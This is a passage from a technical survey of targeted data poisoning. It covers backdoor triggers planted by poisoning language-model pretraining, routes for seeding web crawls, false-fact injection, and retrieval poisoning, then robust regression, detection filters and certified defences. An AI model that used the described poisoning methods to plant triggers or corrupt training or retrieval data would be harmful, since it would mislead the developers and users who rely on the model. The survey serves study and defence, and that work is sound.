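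The number 250 also applies to a simple behaviour, measured right after training on the poisoned text. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger, which switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did follow its triggers, which were meant to affect how a model behaves as an agent, through this later training. It found that small amounts of poison had little effect. In a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1 per cent of its training data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts. At rates of 0.01 and 0.0005 per cent, it worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. If these rates count tokens, the lowest amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly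 more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Each setting had only one training run.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can do this through public comment sections on many websites. It also presents a method for estimating how much of the planted text remains after developers crawl and filter the web.

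### Changing the answer to one question

Without a trigger, the closest equivalent of a chosen test input is a particular factual question. The ideal case is harder to reproduce here because people can word the same question in many ways, and because a large language model may see each document only once and so may not memorise a false one. Experiments that changed an answer generally used hundreds or thousands of false texts.

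Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained language models on short true and false statements about capital cities. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. After 500, two small models, whose training data also included 465 true statements about each country, still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Their answers were therefore split about evenly when true and false statements were about equally common, and were nearly all false when false statements outnumbered true ones by two to one.

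These were very large amounts of false text. At 1,000 statements per country, it made up about 35 per cent of the two small models' training input.

Even then, the false answer did not fully carry over to other uses of the same fact. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to true-or-false questions. False training raised the share of games in which the rule picked the false capital by only 2 to 14 percentage points. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices in the game. A language model's success on one wording is weak evidence of its success on another.

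Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. A small model trained on 100 passages with the false claim repeated the story of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected passages and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. In a single run with 25 false passages, the story appeared in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 1 of 12 in each control. This is the smallest dose in these experiments that appeared to work without a trigger, but the result needs repeating. The training also changed what the model wrote about a whole topic instead of one answer.

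Other studies used much more text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model typically needs 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents before it treats a false fact as true, and more if the fact is implausible. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. Besides teaching the chosen fact, this training made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

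Results on which facts are easiest to change are mixed. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if language models behaved like linear ones, where facts with little supporting data should move most. However, the paper measured the change in a model's preference, which can fall further when the model starts with a strong preference for the truth. When 90 to 100 per cent of the relevant training text was false, models gave the false answer more than 55 per cent of the time. The change often came suddenly after a long period of stability, so a small effect from the first few documents may be a poor guide to the effect of the next few hundred.

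A single false document can corrupt a model's answer if the model reads it when answering rather than training on it. *MIRAGE* (2025) planted one false document in a collection that a language model searched for answers to biomedical questions. The attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the collection held one correct document on the question, and 63 per cent of the time when it held five. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so these rates don't show how much training on one false document would change a model.

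### Adversarial and random errors of the same size

No published experiment appears to compare an adversarial point with a noisy point of the same size at the same test input. Tian and Rizoiu come closest. They matched each false training set with a truthful one that had the same number of added statements in the same positions, and they repeated the truthful training with a different random seed to see how much two clean models disagree. But this compares false statements with true ones. Testing random errors would require a third training set, in which each added statement names a randomly chosen capital.

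A direct test of a single injected point would be simple to set up with numerical targets. One group of networks would train with an extra record whose offset is always $+\delta$, and another with one whose offset is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, chosen by coin toss. To first order, the shifts in prediction should have the same typical size in both groups but average zero only in the second. Class labels would be less suitable because they rarely allow the two kinds of offset to be the same size.

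## Can the damage be limited or the corrupted point found?

With squared loss, a record's influence on the prediction is proportional to the gap between its value and the prediction, so doubling the offset doubles the shift, without limit. A bank can train the model in a way that caps each record's influence, or search for the false record and delete it. Both defences work best where there are many uncorrupted records, but a single false record does little harm there.

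### Capping the pull

The simplest cap is on the target values. A form that accepts only repayments between 0 and 100 per cent rules out offsets above 100 points, and it leaves honest records unchanged if real repayments never fall outside that range. A tighter cap would distort honest records. If the bank recorded every repayment above 90 per cent as 90, its model would underestimate how much its best customers repay.

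Huber loss caps the pull instead of the target. For a residual $r$ and a threshold $c$, it is

$$\rho_c(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le c \\ c|r| - \tfrac12 c^2 & \text{if } |r| > c . \end{cases}$$

A record within $c$ of the prediction pulls on the fit as it would under squared loss, and every record further away pulls with the same strength, $c$. In a linear model, the prediction shifts by the pull times the leverage $h$, so it shifts by at most $ch$ as long as the uncorrupted records all stay within $c$ of the fitted line.

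On the five-point line, with $c = 2$ and an offset of 10, Huber loss cuts the shift from 1.67 to 0.4 at $z = 0$ and from 3.75 to 1.2 at $z = 2$. An offset of 1,000 would produce the same shifts. But the cap on the shift is proportional to leverage, so it is loosest where the prediction is easiest to move.

The formula no longer applies at $z = 6$, where it gives 7.6, because tilting the line that far puts it more than $c$ from the uncorrupted record at 2. Huber loss then caps that record's pull on the line too. If the five uncorrupted records lie exactly on a line, the shift is 8.2, slightly more than the 7.9 under squared loss.

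Beyond $z = 6$, the shift in the prediction has no upper limit. A record at $z$ pulls on the line's slope with a force of at most $cz$, and the honest records can pull back with at most $c(2+1+0+1+2) = 6c$. At $z = 7$ the line therefore follows the false record whatever its target value, and an offset of 1,000 shifts the prediction by 998. Under squared loss, the same offset would shift it by 836.

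Absolute loss, $|r|$, goes further and gives every record the same pull. Its prediction for a group of matching borrowers is their median. If five of them repaid 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, adding an invented sixth who repaid 100 per cent raises the median from 70 to 72.5, and so does adding one who repaid 5,000 per cent instead. The average would rise to 75 in the first case and to 892 in the second.

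These methods lose some accuracy on clean data. When the noise is Gaussian, Huber loss with a commonly used threshold of 1.35 noise standard deviations needs about 5 per cent more records than squared loss to reach the same accuracy, and the median needs about 57 per cent more.

Skewed data cause a worse problem, which more records don't solve. Suppose nine in ten borrowers in some group repay in full and the tenth repays nothing. Their average repayment is 90 per cent, but the median is 100 and Huber loss with a threshold of 20 points gives 97.8, because both methods treat genuine defaults as outliers. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, give this bias as their reason for preferring Huber loss, with a threshold that rises slowly as the data grow, to a median.

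While the cap holds, even a Cauchy draw can't shift the prediction by more than $ch$. But the cap also lets lopsided zero-mean noise bias the prediction. Suppose a noisy point's offset is +10 one time in ten and −1.11 otherwise, which averages zero. At $z = 0$, with $c = 2$, these offsets shift the prediction by +0.4 and −0.19, an average of −0.13.

### How many bad records does it take?

The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of corrupted records that can push its output arbitrarily far. An average has a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one record can do this however large the file is. The breakdown point of a median is one half. Four invented borrowers who each repaid 5,000 per cent would raise the median of the five above to 80, which is still within the honest range, but a fifth would raise it to 2,540.

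For a line, the number of bad records needed to break the fit also depends on where they are. Under Huber or absolute loss, with five honest records on the line, it takes six bad records at $z = 0$, three at $z = 2$, and only one anywhere beyond 6. If the attacker can choose the input, the breakdown point of both methods is therefore no better than that of squared loss.

### Attacks on a curve of unknown shape

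A nonparametric method assumes only that the curve is smooth, and it predicts mostly from nearby records. An attacker who knows the test input therefore only has to outnumber the honest records near it.

Zhao and Wan study kernel regression, which averages the targets in a window around the test input, and replace its squared loss with Huber loss. They assume an attacker who knows everything, including the true curve, and can change up to $q$ of the $n$ target values to anything. In one example, 10,000 inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and each window extends 0.05 to either side, so it holds about 1,000 records. With 250 altered records around each of two inputs, the estimate still follows the true curve closely. With 1,000 around each, most of the records in those windows are false, and the estimate has a spike at both inputs. To make most of the records in a single window false, an attacker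 would need to alter slightly more than 500, or 5 per cent of the file.

Write $b$ for the window's radius, $d$ for the number of input variables and $T$ for the Huber threshold. Zhao and Wan prove that the expected largest error at any input is at most a constant times

$$\frac{Tq}{nb^d} + b + \frac{\ln n}{\sqrt{nb^d}} .$$

The first term is the effect of the attack, since a window holds about $nb^d$ records and each altered record pulls with a strength of at most about $T$. The second is the bias from averaging over a window in which the curve changes, and the third is ordinary noise. The bound holds at the worst input, so it also holds at one the attacker chose in advance.

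A wider window holds more uncorrupted records, but averaging over it also flattens the estimated curve. In the example, the true curve is a sine wave with a peak of 1. With clean data, an equally weighted average estimates the peak as 0.98 with a radius of 0.05 and as 0.76 with a radius of 0.2. The best radius grows with the size of the attack, roughly as $(q/n)^{1/(d+1)}$, and the error at the worst input is of the same order when that radius is used.

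No method can do much better. An attacker can hide a bump of height and radius $r$ by changing some of the roughly $nr^d$ records under it. Because noise already blurs the difference between a curve with the bump and one without it, changing a share of about $r$ of those records makes the two look alike. That takes about $nr^{d+1}$ changes, and setting this equal to $q$ gives an error of about $(q/n)^{1/(d+1)}$, the same rate as before. If an attacker controls 1 per cent of the records, the error is around 0.1 with one input variable and 0.46 with five, leaving out constants.

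The proof assumes that the curve's slope is bounded, that extreme noise is rare, and that no part of the input range is short of data. If the density of the data can fall towards zero somewhere, the attacker can target that region, and there is no useful bound on the worst error. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover test inputs where data is sparse, which are the ones where a single false record is most dangerous.

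Zhao and Wan also propose correcting spikes by replacing the estimate with the closest curve whose slope never exceeds a chosen limit. This brings the average squared error close to the best possible rate, but leaves the bound on the worst error unchanged. The correction is slow with many input variables, and a limit set too low would flatten real features of the curve.

### Smoothing splines

More surprisingly, a classical method that keeps squared loss can also resist corruption. A smoothing spline is the curve $g$ that minimises

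$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(g(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\int g''(x)^2\,dx ,$$

where the second term penalises bending. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, prove that its error vanishes as the data grow, both on average and at the worst input, if the corrupted share of the records also shrinks to zero. If that share stays constant, no method can make the error vanish for every curve of the kind they consider.

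This works because the attacker is assumed to write only target values between $-M$ and $M$, on the grounds that anyone could spot and delete larger ones. Under this limit, a record's influence shrinks as honest data accumulate around it, whereas a record with an unlimited value could still move the spline any distance. The result covers a single input variable, with inputs spread fairly evenly over the range.

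Up to about $n^{0.4}$ corrupted records do not slow the rate at which the average squared error falls. For the error at the worst input, the limit is about $n^{0.5}$. In a file of a million records, these limits are roughly 250 and 1,000. Above them, the penalty $\lambda$ must grow with the number of corrupted records, so whoever sets it needs an estimate of that number. The larger penalty also flattens real bends in the curve.

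Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole file and then replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the records, including their inputs. If the noise is known only to have a finite variance, the attack adds error of order $\epsilon$ to the best achievable average squared error. If extreme noise is very rare, it adds only about $\epsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The difference arises because false records are harder to distinguish from genuine ones when the noise is heavy-tailed. For example, if 1 per cent of the records lie ten standard deviations above the mean, they could be genuine noise of finite variance. They nevertheless shift the average by 0.1 standard deviations, which gives a squared error of 0.01, equal to $\epsilon$.

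The table shows the attack's contribution to each of these bounds for one input variable, leaving out constants and logarithms. It applies once that contribution exceeds the ordinary error.

| Method | Attacker's limits | Average squared error | Error at the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber kernel regression with correction, Zhao and Wan | Changes $q$ targets to any value | $(q/n)^{3/2}$ | $(q/n)^{1/2}$ |
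| Smoothing spline, Moradi and colleagues | Changes $q$ targets to values within $\pm M$ | $(q/n)^{4/3}$ | $(q/n)^{3/5}$ |
| Best possible with finite-variance noise, Li and Neykov | Replaces a share $\epsilon$ of whole records | $\epsilon$ | No bound |

A bound on the average error only loosely limits the error at one chosen input. An average squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 on one input in 10,000, and the loan applicant needs a large error on only one input.

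### The false record's own residual

The usual search for a false record starts with the records that fit worst, so it can miss the most harmful ones. A false record's residual after training is only $\delta/(1+h)$, which is smallest where the record does the most harm, as on the five-point line earlier.

Refitting the line without the record restores the full gap, $\delta$. Dividing the residual by one minus the record's leverage in the enlarged file gives the same answer without refitting. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) use this identity to analyse their own detection method in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*.

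Recovering the offset doesn't fully solve the problem, because an honest record at $z = 6$ would also lie far from a line fitted without it. If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$, the record's typical distance from that line is $\tau\sqrt{1+h}$. The next table shows a false record with an offset of $5\tau$.

| Test input $z$ | Residual after training | Gap after refitting without it | Typical gap for an honest record | Ratio of the two gaps |
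|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.2\tau$ | $5\tau$ | $1.1\tau$ | 4.6 |
| 2 | $3.1\tau$ | $5\tau$ | $1.3\tau$ | 4.0 |
| 6 | $1.0\tau$ | $5\tau$ | $2.2\tau$ | 2.3 |

If the bank deletes every record with a ratio above 3, a single false record that survives can shift the prediction by at most $3\tau h/\sqrt{1+h}$, which is $0.5\tau$, $1.4\tau$ and $5.2\tau$ at the three inputs. This is always less than three times the clean prediction's standard deviation. However, the filter deletes about 27 of every 10,000 genuine records if the noise is Gaussian, and more if it has heavy tails. Some of these may be the only genuine evidence about an unusual kind of borrower.

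An adversary who knows the cut-off can stay just below it. Where leverage is low, an offset of $2.9\tau$ always passes, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2.9\tau$ exceeds the cut-off 30 per cent of the time. Noise is easier to catch only because some of its draws are large. The filter gives the same result for an adversarial point and a noisy point with the same offset.

Filters that check one record at a time are even less effective against a group of invented records. In the earlier bank example, 250 invented borrowers who repaid in full raised a prediction from 70 to 80 per cent. If residuals there have a standard deviation of 30 points, each invented record is only one standard deviation from the clean prediction. To detect the corruption, the bank would have to notice that 250 borrowers had the same details and all repaid in full.

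Copies also defeat the refitting test, as they do the jackknife, because each one holds the line in place when the other is deleted.

Attackers can exploit this. In an early demonstration on linear classifiers, researchers added 3 per cent of poisoned records in tight clusters, and the defender then discarded the most anomalous 5 per cent of each class. Test error still rose from 3 to 24 per cent for a spam classifier and from 12 to 29 per cent for a film-review classifier. The attacks evaded several kinds of filter, including those based on distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbours and training loss. Clustering helped with the last two because a clustered record has close neighbours, and the record's loss is low once the model has fitted the cluster. These attacks aimed at overall accuracy, though, and did less damage on some other datasets.

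### Influence scores

Another approach looks for records with an unusual effect on the model. The most common score, self-influence, estimates how much a record's presence in the training data reduces the model's loss on that same record. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared it with three other scores on images and tabular data. Self-influence found randomly mislabelled examples well when more than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. None of the four scores could find anomalous inputs, such as pictures from a different collection. The comparison covered only accidental errors, at rates far above one record in a file.

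For a linear model, the usual first-order version of self-influence is proportional to the squared residual times the record's leverage in the enlarged file, or

$$\delta^2\,\frac{h}{(1+h)^3} .$$

With an offset of 10 on the five-point line, this gives 11.6 at $z = 0$, 14.6 at $z = 2$ and 3.4 at $z = 6$. The most damaging of the three records gets the lowest score because the line has already moved to fit it. Myrtakis and colleagues added up each example's effects during training rather than relying on the final model alone, partly because influential examples can look harmless by the end.

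Zhang and colleagues score training records by their effect on decisions. Their model predicts the cost of each link in a road grid, and a program picks the lowest-cost route. The method uses a small set of clean records to find which training records push the model towards wrong routes, and gives those less weight. Regret is the extra cost of the chosen route compared with the best one. When Gaussian noise corrupted 20 per cent of the training records, reweighting removed 39 per cent of the regret that the noise caused.

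Reweighting no longer helped when an adversary changed each chosen record's costs by just enough to alter its best route. Corrupted records had worse scores on average, but the difference was too small to identify them. This is because a corrupted record's score equals its clean score plus a term proportional to the size of the corruption, so the smallest change that alters the route also shifts the score the least.

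This test shows that such corruption is hard to detect, but not that it is harmful. On the road grid, the model trained on corrupted data had a regret of 1.241, compared with 1.242 for one trained on clean data, so there was no damage for any defence to repair.

A further experiment did cause some damage by shifting each corrupted record a fixed distance in the direction most likely to change its best route. It compared reweighting against two other methods, Huber loss and trimming. Trimming repeatedly discards the records with the largest residuals and refits the model.

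| Corruption | No defence | Huber loss | Trimming | Reweighting | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 20% of records | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| Directed shift, 40% of records | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.826 |

Trimming worked best against the noise and worst against the directed shifts, where it discarded clean records as often as corrupted ones. Against these shifts, both trimming and Huber loss did worse than no defence. Trimming was given the true share of corrupted records, which a real defender would have to guess.

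The Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 2 on each of the grid's 24 links, had a typical total length of nearly 10, while the directed shift had a total length of only 1.5. The comparison therefore shows that residuals reveal large errors and miss small ones, not that random errors are easier to detect than deliberate ones.

Reweighting requires collecting records that are certain to be clean. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of these records in one series of tests with 500 training records, a fifth of them corrupted. With five or ten clean records, reweighting gave a higher regret than no defence, and with 20 the two were about equal. Reweighting became clearly useful at 50.

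## What can be guaranteed when the attacker knows the test input?

A defence that stops every attack tried so far may fail against a new one. A guarantee has to cover every change an attacker could make within the poisoning budget $\eta$. Learning theorists have proved such guarantees for the average test input, and a certificate gives one for a single prediction.

### Scoring a learner under attack

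In the game that Chornomaz and colleagues set out, the attacker sees the training set $S$, which has $n$ examples, and the target example $(z, y)$, then turns $S$ into an altered set $S'$ within the poisoning budget. Hanneke and colleagues score the learner by its adversarial risk,

$$P_{S,(z,y)}\bigl[\,\text{for some allowed } S' \text{, the learner's prediction at } z \text{ is not } y\,\bigr] .$$

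Adversarial risk counts both the predictions that are wrong without an attack and those that an attack can make wrong. If a model is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs without an attack, and an attacker could change 3 per cent of its predictions, the adversarial risk is between 5 and 8 per cent.

The lowest achievable risk depends on how flexible the available rules are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, $d$, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose income is above some threshold. The bank can choose a threshold that approves or rejects any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so $d = 1$. For a linear classifier with 20 weights, including the intercept, $d = 20$.

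The guarantees also depend on whether the problem is realizable, meaning that some available rule labels every honest example correctly. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and theorists then measure excess error, which is the adversarial risk minus the error rate of the best available rule. Loan records belong to the agnostic case because two borrowers with identical details may have different outcomes.

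### A poisoned coin

Hanneke and colleagues reduce the agnostic case to a game with only one possible input, so every corrupted record lies at the test input. Each record is a toss of the same coin, and the learner must predict one more toss.

A learner sees 101 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that a target toss will match whichever side came up more often. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time, and no learner can do better. Suppose an attacker knows that the target toss is heads and may change one of the 101 tosses. The learner is wrong if tails lead, which has a probability of 0.5. It is also wrong if heads lead by 51 to 50, because the attacker can reverse that majority by changing one head to a tail. This narrow lead has a probability of 0.079, so the error rises from 0.500 to 0.579.

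Changing one toss at random leaves the error at 0.500. An attacker who reads all 101 tosses but doesn't know the target toss also leaves it at 0.500, because their change can't depend on the target. The entire increase comes from knowing the right answer at the test input. An attacker who knows it can raise the error to 0.840 by changing five tosses, and to 0.977 by changing ten.

The learner can protect itself by picking a few tosses at random and taking a majority vote of only those. If the attacker can't see which tosses the learner picked, the changed toss will often not be among them. But using fewer tosses also makes the prediction less accurate when there is no attack, as the next table shows for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

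| Tosses that vote | Error on a fair coin after one targeted change | Error on a 60:40 coin without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.480 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.449 |
| 101 | 0.579 | 0.404 |
| Best possible without an attack | 0.500 | 0.400 |

A vote of 11 is the best compromise of the three, with an excess error of no more than 0.049 in either column.

### Why the excess error is of order √η

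The same trade-off gives the general rate. Suppose the prediction is the majority vote of $k$ randomly chosen tosses. On average $\eta k$ of them are corrupted, and each of these matters only if the other votes are nearly tied, which has probability about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The attack therefore adds about $\eta\sqrt{k}$ to the error. The majority is also an unreliable guide to the more likely side when the coin's bias is within about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of one half, which adds up to about $1/\sqrt{k}$ more. The two terms are equal at $k = 1/\eta$, where each is about $\sqrt\eta$.

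No learner can improve on this order. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that a learner predicts heads after seeing honest tosses of a coin with probability $p$ of heads, and let $\eta = 0.01$. A sensible learner has a low $F$ at $p = 0.4$ and a high one at $p = 0.6$, say 0.1 and 0.9. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains ten intervals of width $2\eta = 0.02$, so $F$ must rise by at least 0.08 across one of them.

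The attacker chooses a coin whose $p$ is in the middle of that interval. If the target toss is heads, they change about 1 per cent of the tosses so that the data look as if $p$ were at the lower end of the interval. If it is tails, they make the data look as if $p$ were at the upper end. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the excess error is then at least half the rise in $F$, or 0.04 here.

A learner could avoid this with a flatter $F$, but it would make more mistakes even without an attack. If $F$ were only 0.6 at $p = 0.6$, the excess error there would be 0.08. Collecting more tosses doesn't help, because the attacker's budget is a share of the data and grows with it.

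With $d$ different coins, each appears in about $n/d$ records. An attacker who knows which coin the target comes from can use the whole budget on that coin and corrupt a share $d\eta$ of its tosses. The excess error is then of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$. This argument requires the adversary to choose the coins' biases independently at random, since otherwise the learner might infer the target coin's bias from the others.

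### When a perfect rule exists

Gao and colleagues proved that in the realizable case, targeted poisoning does not prevent learning if the corrupted share shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Suppose an attacker can change 100 records in a file of a million. A learner that trains on 100 randomly chosen records has at most a 1 per cent chance of including a corrupted one, provided the attacker can't see which records were chosen. As the file grows, the learner can use larger samples and still keep this chance small.

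Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who knows the learner's random choices by splitting the file into parts, training a model on each, and taking a majority vote. With 10,000 parts of 100 records each, the 100 corrupted records can affect at most 1 per cent of the votes.

Learning can fail badly if the corrupted share stays constant, however small. In Gao and colleagues' example, the inputs lie on two circles, one for each label. The attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around the target and on a matching arc of the other circle. A different linear rule then fits the altered labels perfectly. Any learner that could learn this rule from honest data will learn it here too. With enough data, such a learner will probably get the target wrong, and its adversarial risk is close to 1.

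Hanneke and colleagues avoid this outcome by giving up on perfect accuracy. They divide the file into about $7\eta n$ parts of roughly $1/(7\eta)$ records, so the models don't get more data as the file grows. For one corrupted record in 10,000, that means seven models with about 1,429 records each. Their proof has four steps:

1. An existing learner has an expected error of at most $d/(m+1)$ after $m$ honest records, so each model's error is at most $7\eta d$.
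2. On average, then, at most a share $7\eta d$ of the models are wrong about the target. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of them are wrong is at most $42\eta d$.
3. The attacker can reach at most another sixth of the models.
4. Outside the cases in step 2, at most a third of the models are therefore wrong, and the majority is right.

The adversarial risk is thus at most $42\eta d$. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for any class of rules that meets a mild condition, there are distributions on which every learner's risk is at least $\eta d/32$ or 1 per cent, whichever is smaller. For $d \ge 2$, their proof uses a distribution on $d$ inputs in which all but one are rare, each with probability $\eta/2$. If the target is one of the rare inputs, there is at least an even chance that the attacker can relabel every training record that matches it. The learner then has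 no information about the right answer. As with leverage in linear regression, the danger is greatest where there are few clean records.

These bounds show how the risk grows with $\eta$ and $d$, but not how large it is. For $d = 20$ and one corrupted record in 10,000, the best achievable worst-case risk is between 0.006 and 8.4 per cent. The vote is also usually not a linear classifier, even if every model in it is. For a method that returns a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues prove a bound of $20\eta d^3$, which is 16 here and therefore useless, because risk cannot exceed 1.

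### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, a learner that makes no random choices can fail almost completely. Hanneke and colleagues show that any sensible deterministic learner predicts heads exactly half the time for some coin. For that coin, almost every set of $n$ tosses is within roughly $\sqrt n$ changes of one that produces the opposite prediction, so an attacker who can make that many changes can almost always cause an error. Against the majority vote, changing 100 of 10,000 fair tosses (1%) raises the error to about 0.977, and so does changing 1,000 of a million (0.1%).

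The best rule for predicting a coin flip is wrong at most half the time, so an error near 1 is at least about twice the lowest possible error. Hanneke and colleagues also found a deterministic learner whose risk is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order $d\eta$. They leave open how small that constant can be.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that randomised learners can do better. For a finite list of $m$ rules, their learner picks rule $r$ with probability proportional to

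$$e^{-tL(r)}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{\eta}} ,$$

where $L(r)$ is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and the only rules are "always lend" and "never lend", which are wrong on 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the records. An attacker who changes 1 per cent of the records can swap these figures. A learner that always picks the better rule would then reverse its decision, but this one only lowers its probability of lending from 52 to 48 per cent. When the rules differ more clearly, with error rates of 30 and 70 per cent, it picks the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

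For an infinite class with VC dimension $d$, the learner first uses a small random sample to choose a finite list of representative rules. If the file contains at least $1/\eta$ records, its excess error is at most

$$36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\ln\frac{e}{d\eta} .$$

Chornomaz and colleagues also show that, for large enough samples, every learner has an excess error of at least $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$ on some distribution. The rate is therefore $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from constants and the logarithm.

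The attacker doesn't gain from seeing the learner's random numbers if the learner draws one number between 0 and 1 and lends when that number is below its calculated probability of lending. In the example above, the attack changes the decision only if the number falls between 0.48 and 0.52, which happens about 4 per cent of the time, whether or not the attacker has seen it. A deterministic learner is more vulnerable because the adversary can choose a coin for which the learner is evenly balanced. Here the adversary must choose the coin before the learner draws its number.

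### What the rates imply for one corrupted record

If the attacker can change only one record, $\eta = 1/n$. The rate becomes $d/n$ in the realizable case and $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, in the agnostic case. These are also the rates at which error falls with more data when nobody attacks. For a suitably designed learner, changing one record with full knowledge of the target therefore does no more damage, in order of magnitude, than chance variation in which records the bank collected. The near-total failure of deterministic learners takes about $\sqrt n$ changes. A single targeted change to 10,000 fair tosses raises the error of a majority vote by only about 0.008.

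This comparison is only about orders of magnitude. For $d = 20$ and one bad record in 10,000, Chornomaz and colleagues' upper bound on the excess error is 11.6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when the file has more than about 4.6 million records. Their lower bound on the effect of poisoning requires more than $1/\eta$ records, so it doesn't apply when $\eta = 1/n$, and the lower limit on excess error then comes from ordinary sampling error.

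The rates also don't apply to every method a bank might use. If the bank copies the label of the single most similar borrower, one false record that matches the applicant can decide the prediction, so the adversarial risk can be close to 1 however large the file is. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, were often more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that models that memorise their data are easier to mislead at a chosen input.

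Even for the best learner, the rates are averages over test inputs, so neither result gives a guarantee for any particular applicant. An adversarial risk of 1 per cent, for example, could mean that one applicant in 100 can always get a false approval and the other 99 never can.

### Certificates from voting

A certificate guarantees that an individual prediction will stay the same if up to a given number of training records are corrupted. This number is easy to calculate when the data is split into parts and the models trained on each part vote. Suppose a bank divides 10,000 records into 50 parts and trains a model on each. For one applicant, 38 models predict "repaid" and 12 predict "defaulted". Changing one record affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote. After 12 switched votes, "repaid" still wins by 26 to 24, but a thirteenth would make a tie. The prediction therefore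 survives changes to any 12 records, whatever the attacker writes in them.

The guarantee also covers a file that an attacker has already corrupted. If the attacker corrupted at most 12 records, the prediction is the same as it would have been with the original records.

The records must be split so that one change doesn't spread to many parts. If the bank puts the first 200 records in the first part, the next 200 in the second and so on, inserting one record near the top shifts a record into every later part. Gao and colleagues instead assign each record to a part using a fixed random-looking function of its contents, so an added record affects only one part. An overwritten record can affect two, because its old and new contents may belong to different parts. The 38–12 vote would therefore survive only six overwritten records.

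For a numerical prediction, the bank can take the median of the models' outputs. With 51 models, one false record changes one output, so the median moves no further than the next output above or below it, however large the offset.

Training each model on a separate part of the data lowers accuracy, since each learns from only a fiftieth of it. Levine and Feizi introduced an approach that reduces this loss when the attacker can change only labels. As *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes, the inputs are then trustworthy, so a network can first learn useful features from all of them without labels. Only the final classifiers need to learn from separate parts of the data.

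The usual count also assumes that one false label is enough to switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification* instead uses knowledge of the models. If each of the 38 models needed at least two false labels to switch, the attacker would need 26 false labels to force a tie, and the prediction would survive 25 instead of 12.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models by treating the choice of each token as a classification with many classes. Suppose token A has 20 votes and tokens B and C have 15 each. An attacker who switches three votes from A to B puts B ahead, 18 to 17, because each switch closes the gap by two. Switching a vote from C to B closes it by only one, so the attacker would need six of those switches.

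The paper also certifies groups of predictions against an attacker with one budget for all of them. This can give a stronger guarantee than certifying each prediction separately, which assumes the attacker can corrupt a different set of parts for each one.

### Random labels as a defence

Random label errors can also protect a prediction against errors chosen by an attacker. Hanneke and colleagues credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2020 using randomised smoothing. The bank flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a model, and repeats this many times with new random flips. It then predicts the label that most of the models give.

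Suppose the flip probability is 40 per cent. A record labelled "repaid" keeps that label in 60 per cent of training runs. If an attacker changes it to "defaulted", the random flips turn it back to "repaid" in 40 per cent of runs. The attack changes only how often each label appears, so no outcome of training can become more than 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely. If fewer than a third of the models predict "defaulted" before the attack, fewer than half will do so afterwards, and the prediction stays the same.

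This reasoning works for any training method, but it covers only changes to labels. The random flips also increase the amount of data needed. If the bank estimates the vote from a limited number of training runs, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Counting the labels an attacker must change

Gupta and colleagues try to measure the robustness of an existing dataset without changing the training method. They look for the smallest number of labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits every label and gives the test input the class the attacker wants. In a set of 1,404 handwritten zeros and fours, relabelling two zeros as fours was enough for one test image of a zero to be classified as a four.

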